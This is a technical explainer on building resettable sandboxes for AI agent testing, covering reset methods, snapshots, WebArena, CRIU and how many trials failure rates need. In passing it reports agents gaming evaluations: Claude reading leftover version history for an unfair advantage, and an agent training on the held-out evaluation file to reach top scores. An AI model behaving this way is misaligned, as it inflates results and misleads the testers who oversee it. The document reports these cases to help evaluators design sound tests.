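# Resettable sandboxes for testing AI agents with real side effects

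## How agents change the systems they act on, and what resetting means

A resettable sandbox is a test environment for an AI agent that testers can return to a known starting state. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent edits files, changes database records, posts to websites and moves money. Many of these changes remain after the agent finishes, so a tester who wants to watch it do the same job again has to undo them before each new run.

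How large a change looks has little to do with whether it can be undone. Some changes can be undone completely and easily, and others can't be undone at all. A small support job at an online shop involves both kinds.

### One task, four changes

The shop's checkout code has a bug that adds the $10 delivery fee twice to some orders. A customer who owed $70 has paid $80 and complained. The shop hands the complaint to an agent, which fixes the bug, corrects the customer's record, refunds $10 and emails the customer.

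| Step | What has changed afterwards | Who holds the changed state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the bug | A source file, the project's version history, leftovers from running the tests, perhaps a test server that is still running | The machine on which the agent's commands run |
| 2. Update the record | One row in the customer database: the amount owed goes from $80 to $70 | The shop's database server, which is a different machine |
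| 3. Issue the refund | A refund record, a smaller balance for the shop, a credit on its way to the customer's card | The payment company, then the customer's bank |
| 4. Email the customer | A sent message, a copy in the customer's inbox, and what the customer now knows | Two mail providers and the customer |

The model does all of this by writing text. A program called the harness passes the actions in that text to tools and returns the results. Each request to run a command or use a service is a tool call. Step 1 might take a dozen tool calls, such as opening a file, changing two lines, running the tests, reading the error and trying again. *Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, separates the harness, which keeps the loop, the approvals and the logs, from the environment where commands run, files change and programs start. A tester can therefore reset the environment by wiping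 it and still have the harness's full record of what happened there.

Steps 2 to 4 reach other computers. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for calling the tools of outside services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers offer their data through an MCP server, which an AI application connects to as a client. The payment company Stripe runs an MCP server that lets an agent update a customer or create a refund, though a person has to confirm the refund, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Step 3 of the example therefore waits until someone at the shop approves it.

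Environment state is everything outside the model that its actions can read or change: files, running programs, and records that services hold. It does not include the model's context, which is the text of the task and of everything so far. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats the two as different layers because software can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the environment. If the harness deletes an agent's last two steps from its context, including a $10 refund, the model has no record of the refund, but the customer still has the money.

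A side effect is a change in environment state that remains after the action that made it. It can be intended, like a refund that everybody wanted, or accidental, like a stray test file. Testers also grade agents on their side effects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task checks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, as well as how the agent spoke to the customer.

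One tool call can affect several parties. When the agent asks for the refund, Stripe sends a request to the customer's bank or card issuer, and the customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Stripe does not return the processing fee on the original payment to the shop. If the shop has turned on refund notices and Stripe has the customer and an email address on file, Stripe also emails the customer, who may then learn of the refund before step 4. Some card refunds can be canceled for a short time, but only through Stripe's website for merchants, so an agent that works through tool calls can start such a refund but has no call to cancel it.

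Stripe is an external service, meaning a system whose state the tester can change only through its interface and cannot restore directly. The customer's mail provider is another. The database in step 2 may or may not be one, depending on who controls it. If the shop runs it and keeps backups, the shop's administrators can restore it, even though it lies outside the machine where the agent works. If the shop rents it from a software company that offers no way to restore it, it is an external service.

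### What sandboxes are made of

A sandbox limits what an agent can read, write and modify, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models. Testers build these limits, and the means of resetting the sandbox, from a few standard parts.

A container is an ordinary program that runs with its own set of files and its own view of the machine. Docker, which makes the best-known container software, explains in *What is a container?* that every container starts from an image, a read-only package of the files it needs. Anything the program writes goes into a separate layer that belongs only to that container and is deleted with it. If step 1 takes place in a container, the tester can restore the delivery-fee bug for the next attempt by deleting the container and starting another from the same image.

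A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. One definition in *Virtual Machine (VM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is a complete stack of virtualized hardware, operating system and applications. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, but each virtual machine boots its own. Virtual machines therefore start more slowly than containers, which are ready in about a second. A virtual machine is also more strongly isolated from its host, which matters when the agent writes and runs code that nobody has read. The two are often combined, as in cloud servers, which are usually virtual machines with many containers inside.

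A snapshot is a stored copy of an environment's state at one moment, which a tester can use to restore that state. According to NIST's *Snapshot*, the copy generally consists of the differences from a starting image. Snapshots in OpenAI's toolkit save the files in the agent's workspace but not remote storage that appears there as a folder. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose snapshots also include running programs. Snapshots also allow forking, which means starting several separate copies of the environment from one snapshot. A tester could take a snapshot after the bug fix and start ten copies from it, to see how the agent handles the customer ten times without waiting for the bug fix each time.

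A mock is a program that imitates a service's replies without doing the service's work. A mock of the payment company would accept the request for a $10 refund, send back a plausible confirmation and move no money. Coding Horror's *Test Doubles* reports that Gerard Meszaros uses *test double* for any pretend object that replaces a real one during a test. In that vocabulary *mock* has a narrower meaning, but in everyday usage it often covers all test doubles. A *fake object*, according to *Test Double*, typically does the same job as the real component in a much simpler way.

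A replica, by contrast, is the real software, which the tester runs privately with test data. The shop can run a replica of its own database, filled with invented customers, but not of Stripe or a bank, because it does not have their software. Stripe does offer its own sandboxes, which it keeps separate from live accounts.

### Reset, isolation, rollback, replay and compensation

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A reset returns the environment to a defined starting state before the next trial. For the shop task, the starting state is a codebase with the bug in it, a record that reads $80, no refund and no email. If the tester leaves the database out of that definition, each reset will restore the code, but changes to the record will carry over into later trials.

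Isolation keeps changes from leaving the sandbox, but it doesn't keep them from accumulating inside. For example, a tester might cut the container off from the network and give it a replica of the customer database, stored on a Docker volume, which persists after the container is removed. If the tester kept no copy of the original rows, no effect can escape this sandbox, but the tester can't reset it. The record is $70 after the first trial and still $70 when a new container starts, so the second agent may reasonably conclude that somebody has already dealt with the complaint. Anthropic saw a milder case in its own tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

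The opposite arrangement is just as easy to build. The tester puts the code and the database replica in a container, saves a clean copy of both, and leaves the network open with a working key to the shop's real Stripe account. Between trials the code and the replica return exactly to their starting state, but the refunds remain. Stripe accepts several refunds against one charge as long as they do not add up to more than the charge, so if the agent does its job every time, the first eight trials send the customer a total of $80. The ninth refund fails, and the ninth agent gets the blame for an error that the first eight trials caused. This sandbox can reset its own contents, but it is not isolated. Guo and colleagues describe the same mismatch in an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files leaves a report that no longer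 agrees with the database.

Rollback replaces the current state with an earlier snapshot. A tester may use it to reset a private sandbox, where discarding everything since the start is safe because nobody else works there. People also roll back systems in use to some point in the middle of the work, which can erase other people's changes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent's tool edit a file, let another writer change the file, and then restored the saved original. In all eight such cases, this erased the other writer's change along with the agent's. Similarly, a shop that rolled its live database back to an earlier snapshot would lose every order that had come in since.

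Replay means running a recorded sequence of events again from whatever state the system is in, without restoring anything. Guo and colleagues used it to measure their system's speed. They recorded an agent's tool calls, then sent the same calls through their system and the systems they compared it with, because a live model might have chosen different actions each time. This is a sound use inside a sandbox, but against the real Stripe account, a replay that submitted the recorded refund as a new request would pay the customer another $10.

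Compensation is a later action meant to cancel an earlier one. The $10 refund in step 3 is an example, since it makes up for the overcharge. It adds to the history without erasing the original $80 payment, and Stripe keeps its fee on that payment. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booking for a fee. If the agent had refunded the wrong customer, the shop would have to ask that customer for the money back or charge the card again, and the customer would know either way.

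A single rollback command can combine these operations. Guo and colleagues' system restores local files and programs from a snapshot but repairs a remote database by compensation. It saves the old values of the affected rows before each change, then writes them back during a rollback, starting with the latest change. It rejects any request it could not compensate for. If nobody else is using the database, the restored rows match the starting data, and a tester can count the rollback as a reset. This method is much less useful for an email, because there is no saved value to write back.

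### Which of the four changes can go back

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The bug fix meets all three requirements as long as it happens in a container that the tester controls. The customer record meets them in a replica. In the live database, whether it meets them depends on backups, permissions, and whether anyone outside the shop has already acted on the new figure. The refund fails the second requirement because the shop can send requests to Stripe and the bank but cannot change their records. The email fails the third once it reaches the customer, even if the shop has a perfect copy of the mailbox from that morning.

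A tester who wants to run the shop task fifty times can undo the first change between runs, and the second with some preparation, but not the third or fourth. Testers usually replace the real refund and email with substitutes they control. Restoring a file is easier than determining whether an agent's behaviour towards these substitutes is good evidence of how it would behave towards the real bank and customer.

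## Why a test must start from the same state many times

Agents behave differently from run to run, so the shop's tester can't judge from one correct refund how often the agent fails. The tester can estimate a failure rate only from many trials, and the estimate is sound only if the trials are independent and start from the same state. The tester resets the sandbox before each trial to meet both conditions.

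A board game is easy to start from the same state many times. A chess position consists of the pieces on the board and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is and which side may still castle. It fits on one line of text, so a programmer can set up the same position a million times, and nothing left over from one game affects the next. The shop task is harder to reset because its starting state is spread across several systems, and a tester has to restore or replace each part separately.

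### Identical trials, different results

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs. They ran six agents on all 500 real open-source software problems in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark, ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 trials. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word. In one pair of trials at that setting, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its plan slightly differently. In one trial it then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

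An overall score can hide most of this variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, one unchanged agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across five rounds, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some rounds and failed in others. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 in one trial and 0.10 in another.

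Clean resets do not remove this variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026) gave every trial its own container and carried nothing over. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts late flights. The accuracy score had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across identical trials of a typical pairing, which was larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three trials each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 trials of each.

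### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer in 1% of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all avoid this mistake is 0.99^*n*. In general, the chance of seeing a failure of probability *p* at least once in *n* such trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1%, the tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

| Trials | Chance of seeing a 1% failure at least once | Highest failure rate still plausible if no trial fails (95% limit) |
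|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 1.0% |

The last column gives an upper limit, *p*, on the agent's failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. At that rate, a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does no harm. Fifty clean trials of the shop task are compatible with an agent that refunds the wrong person once in every 20 attempts.

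Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a rare failure of this kind in 10 of their 312 trials. The agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and those ten trials included the seven highest scores. At that rate, three trials would include a rule-breaking one about 9% of the time. Most testers who ran three would see nothing wrong, and a few would pick a rule-breaking program as the winner.

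Rare successes cause the same problem. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its trials. Two modified versions of the agent then solved seven of those tasks at least once. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it in all eight trials, so the paper treats the seven as tasks the unmodified agent might also have solved, rather than crediting the modifications.

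Comparing two agents can take even more trials. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on their benchmark requires about 9 rounds per agent, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement requires about 36. Each round is 500 trials, so detecting the smaller improvement requires about 18,000 trials of each agent.

### One success, or success every time

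How good an agent looks also depends on what its user needs. A programmer who asks for five versions of a bug fix needs only one to work, while a shop that handles refunds needs every refund to be right. Testers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 0.42.

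*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k and a way to estimate it. The tester runs *n* trials and calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. If seven of ten trials succeed, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.29. The method assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success.

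Across a whole benchmark, these measures also show how much an agent's success rate varies between tasks. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task its own success probability, estimated from repeated attempts. More trials of the delivery-fee complaint will give a more precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that complaint, but little information about how it would handle a lost parcel.

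### What leftovers do to the numbers

All of these calculations go wrong if one trial affects the next. Data left over from earlier trials can change the failure rate, as when Claude read the version history from earlier trials and did better than it should have. It can also make trials fail together. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of failures unrelated to the agent's ability.

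Suppose the tester runs thirty trials in one container before replacing it. In the fourth trial, the agent leaves a test server running on a network port that the shop's tests need. Trials 5 to 30 then fail with the same error, so all 26 recorded failures come from one event.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey many patients from a few clinics, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction. If *n* trials come in batches of *m*, they carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent trials, where *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. It is 0 if trials in a batch are no more alike than trials from different batches, and 1 if every trial in a batch ends the same way.

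Suppose 300 trials run in batches of 30, and the correlation within a batch is only 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the trials count as about 77 independent trials. If none of them fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3.9%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials. At a correlation of 1, the 300 trials count as ten. A full reset after every trial reduces the batch size to one, so the divisor is 1 whatever the correlation would have been.

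The correction adjusts the precision of an estimate but does not remove bias. If every agent after the first can read an earlier solution, the score is too high whether the tester runs 300 trials or 3,000. A tester who has seen no failures also cannot estimate *r* from the results, because identical outcomes don't show which trials vary together. Resetting the sandbox between trials is usually easier than estimating how much error a missing reset has caused.

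### Starting conditions that a file reset misses

Two trials that start with identical files can still be different tests if their computing resources differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. The six settings ranged from a strict limit, where the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strict limit, and the share of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

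Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. As the allowance rose to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but scores changed no more than chance would explain, since most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because agents could use memory-intensive methods. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they begin writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

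The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. A tester has to include memory and time limits when defining the starting state, because these differences did not come from anything left over from earlier runs, and restoring the files more carefully would not have removed them.

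Some testers exclude crashed trials from their results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that runs each task five times and excludes trials that ended because of problems such as a dead sandbox. This is fair if crashes happen at random. If they mostly affect trials that would have failed, as Anthropic observed under strict limits, excluding them overstates the agent's success rate. For example, if 100 trials produce 60 successes, 34 failures and 6 crashes, excluding the crashes gives a success rate of 64%. If all six crashed trials would have failed anyway, the rate should be 60%.

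Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes subtler differences. Its testers examined whether an agent would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the instructions named no provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under a user account called "azureuser", which appeared in every file path the agent saw, so the testers could not tell whether the name had influenced the choice. In another comparison, several models built the same application with Microsoft's .NET tools on Windows and with Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft recommends using neutral folder names and recording the operating system and all software versions with every result, since tools can update themselves between tests.

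A perfect reset would have restored "azureuser" every time. Resetting makes trials alike, so if the starting state is misleading, the tester gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Starting from the middle of a task

Even clean resets that take little time and compute are not enough to test for very rare failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with more than a billion users running agents, a failure with a probability of one in a billion could still occur many times. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion trials without a failure to establish an upper limit that low. Forking can reduce the number of trials needed when a failure develops in stages.

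Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer only after three mistakes in a row. It opens the record of another customer with the same name, changes the amount owed there, and sends the refund to that customer's card. Each mistake has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, given any earlier ones. The full failure therefore has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the tester needs about 3,000 full trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

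With forking, the tester instead estimates each stage separately:

1. Run 100 trials from the beginning and take a snapshot whenever the agent opens the wrong record. This should produce about ten snapshots.
2. Start 100 copies from those snapshots, and take a new snapshot whenever the agent changes the amount owed.
3. Start 100 copies from the new snapshots and count how many send the refund.
4. Multiply the three shares. If each is 10 out of 100, the estimate is 1 in 1,000.

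*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) uses this technique to study rare breakdowns in wireless networks, and its formulas can be used to calculate how many trials it saves. For *N* full trials, the variance of the estimate relative to its squared true value is (1 − *p*)/(*pN*). For the staged method, it is approximately the sum of the same expression over the stages. With three stages, a probability of 0.1 at each, and 100 trials per stage, the sum is 3 × 0.9/(0.1 × 100) = 0.27. Matching that precision would take about 3,700 full trials. The staged estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about half its size, but it is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

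The approximation leaves out the history shared by copies of one snapshot. If nine of the ten snapshots come from trials in which the agent had already misread the complaint, the hundred copies vary less than they appear to, and the correction for batches applies again.

According to López and Azarbahram, the method requires that the tester can restart from a saved state and that what happens after the restart depends on fresh randomness. For an agent, the saved state must include both the environment and the model's context, because an agent that has just opened the wrong record has that record in its context. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves both whenever an agent completes a stage of a long office task. The system uses these snapshots to assemble successful runs, but a tester could use them to look for failures. How much the method saves also depends on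 the resources needed to start each copy of the sandbox, which systems such as *DeltaBox* (2026) are designed to reduce.

Multiplying the stages also assumes that there is no other way to fail. The shop's agent might open the right record and then copy the wrong payment number into the refund request, and the three-stage estimate would not include that failure. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared staged estimates of success with the results of 100 complete trials on each of ten tasks. The staged estimates were accurate for nine tasks when a trial counted as a success only if the agent passed every stage in order. When any correct final answer counted, as it would for most users, the estimates were clearly too low for seven. The error could be larger on other tasks, because these were chosen for being highly sequential.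 If the outcome is dangerous, underestimating its probability makes the agent look safer than it is.

Testers sometimes write the intermediate states by hand instead of saving them from real trials. The agent may then face a tidier situation than it would have created for itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, a hidden common cause. If an agent passes both stages of a task in the 10% of cases where some unnoticed condition holds, and fails both in the rest, separate tests give each stage a pass rate of 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the true probability of passing both stages is 10%.

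They also show that what can be concluded from a test with no successes depends on how far a failure sets the agent back in real use. In a published test, a model had failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. They used this result to calculate how many further attempts could be allowed while keeping the chance of completing the whole task below 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. Their main calculation allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the same forty failures justify only ten if the agent keeps the stages it has already passed.

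## Resetting files, databases and running programs

Before each trial of the shop task, the tester has to restore the buggy checkout code, the customer record that shows $80, and the programs that were running at the start. Files stay on disk after the program that wrote them stops. A running program also keeps data in memory, and that data is lost when the program ends. A database uses both disk and memory, because its server program stores rows in files and keeps recently used ones in memory.

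The simplest reset discards the files, databases and running programs and starts again from a stored package. Returning to a point in the middle of a task takes more work, because the tester has to save the running programs as well as the files.

### Starting again from an image

Docker's *Storage drivers* describes an image as a stack of read-only layers, each holding only its differences from the layer below. In the shop's image, the bottom layer might hold the operating system, the next one Python, and the top one the checkout code. When a container starts, Docker adds an empty writable layer on top. The whole stack appears to programs in the container as one ordinary set of files.

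Those programs read unchanged files directly from the image. When the agent edits the checkout code, Docker does three things:

1. It searches the layers from the newest downwards until it finds the file.
2. It copies the whole file into the writable layer.
3. It changes the copy, which from then on hides the original.

This technique is called copy-on-write, because nothing is copied until a program changes it. An agent that deletes the entire codebase only hides it from its own container, and replacing the container brings it back. Ten containers can share one image while each keeps its own changes. Recent versions of Docker manage the layers with different software but still use copy-on-write.

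Replacing a container restores every file in its image but not the programs that were running, which must start from scratch. A large database server may need some time before it can answer requests. Replacing the container also doesn't reset Docker volumes.

A tester who wants to return to a later point can turn the writable layer into a new image, which Docker calls a commit. A commit keeps edited files and installed packages. According to DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, it loses running services, background jobs and the current settings of the shell (the program that runs typed commands).

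The tester should also keep the finished image, not only the recipe for building it. Rebuilding the image a month later may download newer versions of the same packages, which would slightly change the starting state.

### WebArena's resets

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of reset in *WebArena*, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that the tester runs privately. The sites are replicas built from open-source software. They include a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts, a GitLab server where programmers share code, and a site for managing a shop.

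Each website has its own Docker image, which contains the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. The sites keep no data on outside volumes, so deleting and replacing a site's container resets the whole site. This takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues expected resets to add little to total running time, since the models are slow to respond and many tasks only look up information and need no reset.

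Other tasks change the sites. One tells the agent to delete the reviews written by a scammer called Yoke. If the tester doesn't reset the site afterwards, the next agent given this task will find no such reviews. WebArena grades changes by inspecting the site's data, so that agent could pass by doing nothing. If a later task asked how many reviews a product has, an agent could count correctly and still fail, because the grader's stored answer would date from before the deletion.

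*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how well agents reason, warns that results then depend on the order of the tasks. It requires every environment to have a reset command, but the environment can carry it out by restoring files, restarting services or clearing temporary folders. These resets are very different. For example, clearing the temporary folders would leave the shop's customer record at $70.

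Agents that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while training a model on WebArena tasks for *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*. Their method runs eight agents on the same task and learns from the differences between their scores. In the standard WebArena setup, all eight would use the same copy of each website. The first agent to delete Yoke's reviews would delete them for the other seven, so the scores would partly measure which agent acted first. WebArena's instructions suggest a reset after each run of the whole benchmark, which does not separate tasks within the run.

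Some testers reset the containers between agents. The software in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) does this automatically, so that one agent's edit to a user's profile doesn't affect the next agent. *Environment Maps* (2026) reset all of WebArena's containers before each evaluation run. This gives every agent the same first task, but if the tasks in a run share containers, an agent that completes more of the early tasks also changes the later ones more, so two agents may still face different tests.

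Resetting after every task is slower. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) timed 910 tasks on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark in which agents also have to understand images. The tasks took 2 days and 20 hours without resets and 3 days and 18 hours with them, a difference of about 87 seconds per task. Resets added about a third to the running time, more than Zhou and colleagues' estimate would suggest. The project then rewrote the setup to run tasks in parallel on separate copies, and all 910 finished in about 12 hours, with a reset for each.

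The agent's browser needs a reset too. WebArena logs agents in with a stored cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user to a website. The browser keeps this cookie, so replacing the website's container doesn't renew it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* attributes problems in some earlier runs to cookies and session data that testers had failed to renew between tasks.

### Copying blocks instead of files

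WebArena puts its databases inside the images, which makes resets simple but goes against Docker's advice. Docker recommends volumes for programs that write a lot of data, and warns that databases perform badly when their existing data is in a read-only layer. But a volume remains after its container is deleted, so a tester who used one would need another way to restore the data.

Docker's layered file system performs poorly with databases because it copies whole files. A database may store many thousands of rows in one large file. When the agent changes one amount from $80 to $70, the file system first copies the entire file into the writable layer. Just starting the database server can cause this copy, because the server usually writes to its files at startup.

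Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed most of this copying in *WEBSERV*, a system for running and training web agents. They moved the WebArena sites to Incus, another container system, and stored the sites' data with ZFS or Btrfs, file systems that divide files into small blocks. If a program changes one database row, the file system duplicates only the blocks that contain the change, and the copies of the website share all the others.

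In tests on WebArena's shop, the average launch time fell from 8.963 seconds with Docker to 1.781 seconds with WebServ. Storage for each copy fell from 6.78 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) to 28 MiB, about 240 times less. Memory hardly changed, at 1.63 GiB with Docker and 1.74 GiB with WebServ, because every copy still has to run the whole shop. For 200 copies, Docker would need about 1,360 GiB of disk space and WebServ only 5.5 GiB, but both would need well over 300 GiB of memory.

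Lu and colleagues compared their system with what they call a naïve Docker setup, and a more careful setup might do better. Their launch time also excludes failures. Wang and colleagues copied the WebServ design for the four sites that agents can change. When they ran many copies, requests to the websites often timed out, and the system spent a considerable share of its time retrying container starts. Training on WebArena cost about twice as much as training on a text-based science game, so they skipped some comparisons.

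### Saving a running program

Restarting the shop's test server from an image works well enough at the start of a trial, but it's less useful halfway through, when the server holds some information only in memory. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves running Linux programs so that they can continue later from the same instruction.

A program in memory is called a process, and it may have started other processes. CRIU begins with one process and saves it together with all its descendants. It reads their state through the interface that debuggers use, and writes their memory to image files along with descriptions of their open files, network sockets and threads. (These image files have nothing to do with Docker images.)

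CRIU restores the processes by turning copies of itself into them. CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* describes how it reads the list of memory areas from the image files, fills them with the saved data, and starts each child process in turn, so that parents and children share memory as they did before. CRIU then opens files, creates sockets and restores most other resources. Its own code is still in the memory that the restored program needs, so a small separate piece of code removes it, moves the saved data to its original addresses, restores the timers and threads, and passes control to the program.

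CRIU records which files a process has open but leaves the contents of ordinary files on disk, so the same files must be there when the program is restored. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux, warns that the shared code libraries must also be identical, because a restored program doesn't reload them and calls each function at its old location.

Some programs cannot be saved. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists processes that use physical devices, processes with a debugger attached, and certain kinds of socket. A debugger conflicts with CRIU because both need Linux's debugging interface, which only one program at a time can use on a process. CRIU also cannot save a program with a window on an ordinary Linux desktop, because part of its state is in the separate program that draws the screen. Programs that hold file locks can be saved, but only with a special option.

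Connections to anything outside the saved group need special handling too. CRIU's *External resources* defines an external resource as one that CRIU cannot save and restore without the user's help, usually because part of its state is elsewhere. If the shop's server has an open connection to a database in another container, the tester must save that container as well or find a way to reconnect. CRIU usually won't save a process it can't handle, so the tester learns of the problem before relying on the copy.

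### Saving a whole virtual machine

A snapshot of a virtual machine avoids many of these limits because it includes the operating system. If the shop's server, its database and the program that draws the screen all run in one virtual machine, a snapshot saves them together, and nobody has to list the processes or their connections to each other.

Firecracker runs small virtual machines that start quickly. Its snapshot stores the machine's memory in one file and the state of its emulated hardware in another, according to Firecracker's documentation. The virtual disks are separate files that the user has to manage. A tester who saves only the memory and hardware state will capture all the running programs but not the files on disk that those programs were using.

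Services built on Firecracker can include the disk in their snapshots. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes a service whose snapshots contain the main file system and the memory of all running processes, including background ones. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes a similar feature for containers that run under gVisor, which adds a protective layer between a container and its host. A tester can save one prepared sandbox, with its files and memory, and start many others from it.

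Connections to other machines may break with any of these methods, and Firecracker doesn't guarantee that they will survive. Virtuozzo's *Snapshot XML format* compares restoring a full virtual machine to waking a computer from hibernation. All the files and processes are still there, but network connections may have timed out. Copies of a snapshot may also share random-number state and an outdated clock, which makes their behaviour harder to compare.

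| Method | What returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New container from the original image | Every file in the image | Running programs, volumes, and all work done since the image was built |
| Container commit | Files as they were at the commit | Running programs, shell settings and volumes |
| CRIU | Memory, threads, timers and open files of the chosen processes | The contents of ordinary files, physical devices, and windows on an outside display |
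| Firecracker snapshot | Memory of the whole virtual machine and the state of its imitated hardware | Disks, unless the tester copies them, and possibly network connections |

Memory snapshots are also less portable than images. According to Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots*, its agent sandboxes cannot be restored on a different processor type, with a different version of the sandbox software, or from a different container image. An upgrade of Google's servers can change the software version. A tester who wants to repeat the shop test next year should therefore keep the original image and a script that prepares the starting state, and treat memory snapshots as temporary.

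### When files and memory disagree

Suppose the agent fixes the delivery-fee bug and starts a test server, which loads the corrected code into memory. Before the next trial, the tester restores the old source file but leaves the server running. The next agent sees the bug in the file, then sends the server a test order and gets the right fee. It might conclude that the bug is harmless, or it might make a wrong change to the file and still pass the test, because the server is still running the previous agent's fix.

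The opposite mismatch occurs if the tester restores the memory but not the files. Suppose the tester takes a snapshot of the database server's memory while the record still says $80. The agent then changes the record to $70, and the server writes the new figure to disk. After the restore, the server may return $80 from the copy of the row in its memory, even though the file says $70. It may also have an outdated list of which parts of the file are free, and overwrite newer data the next time it saves something.

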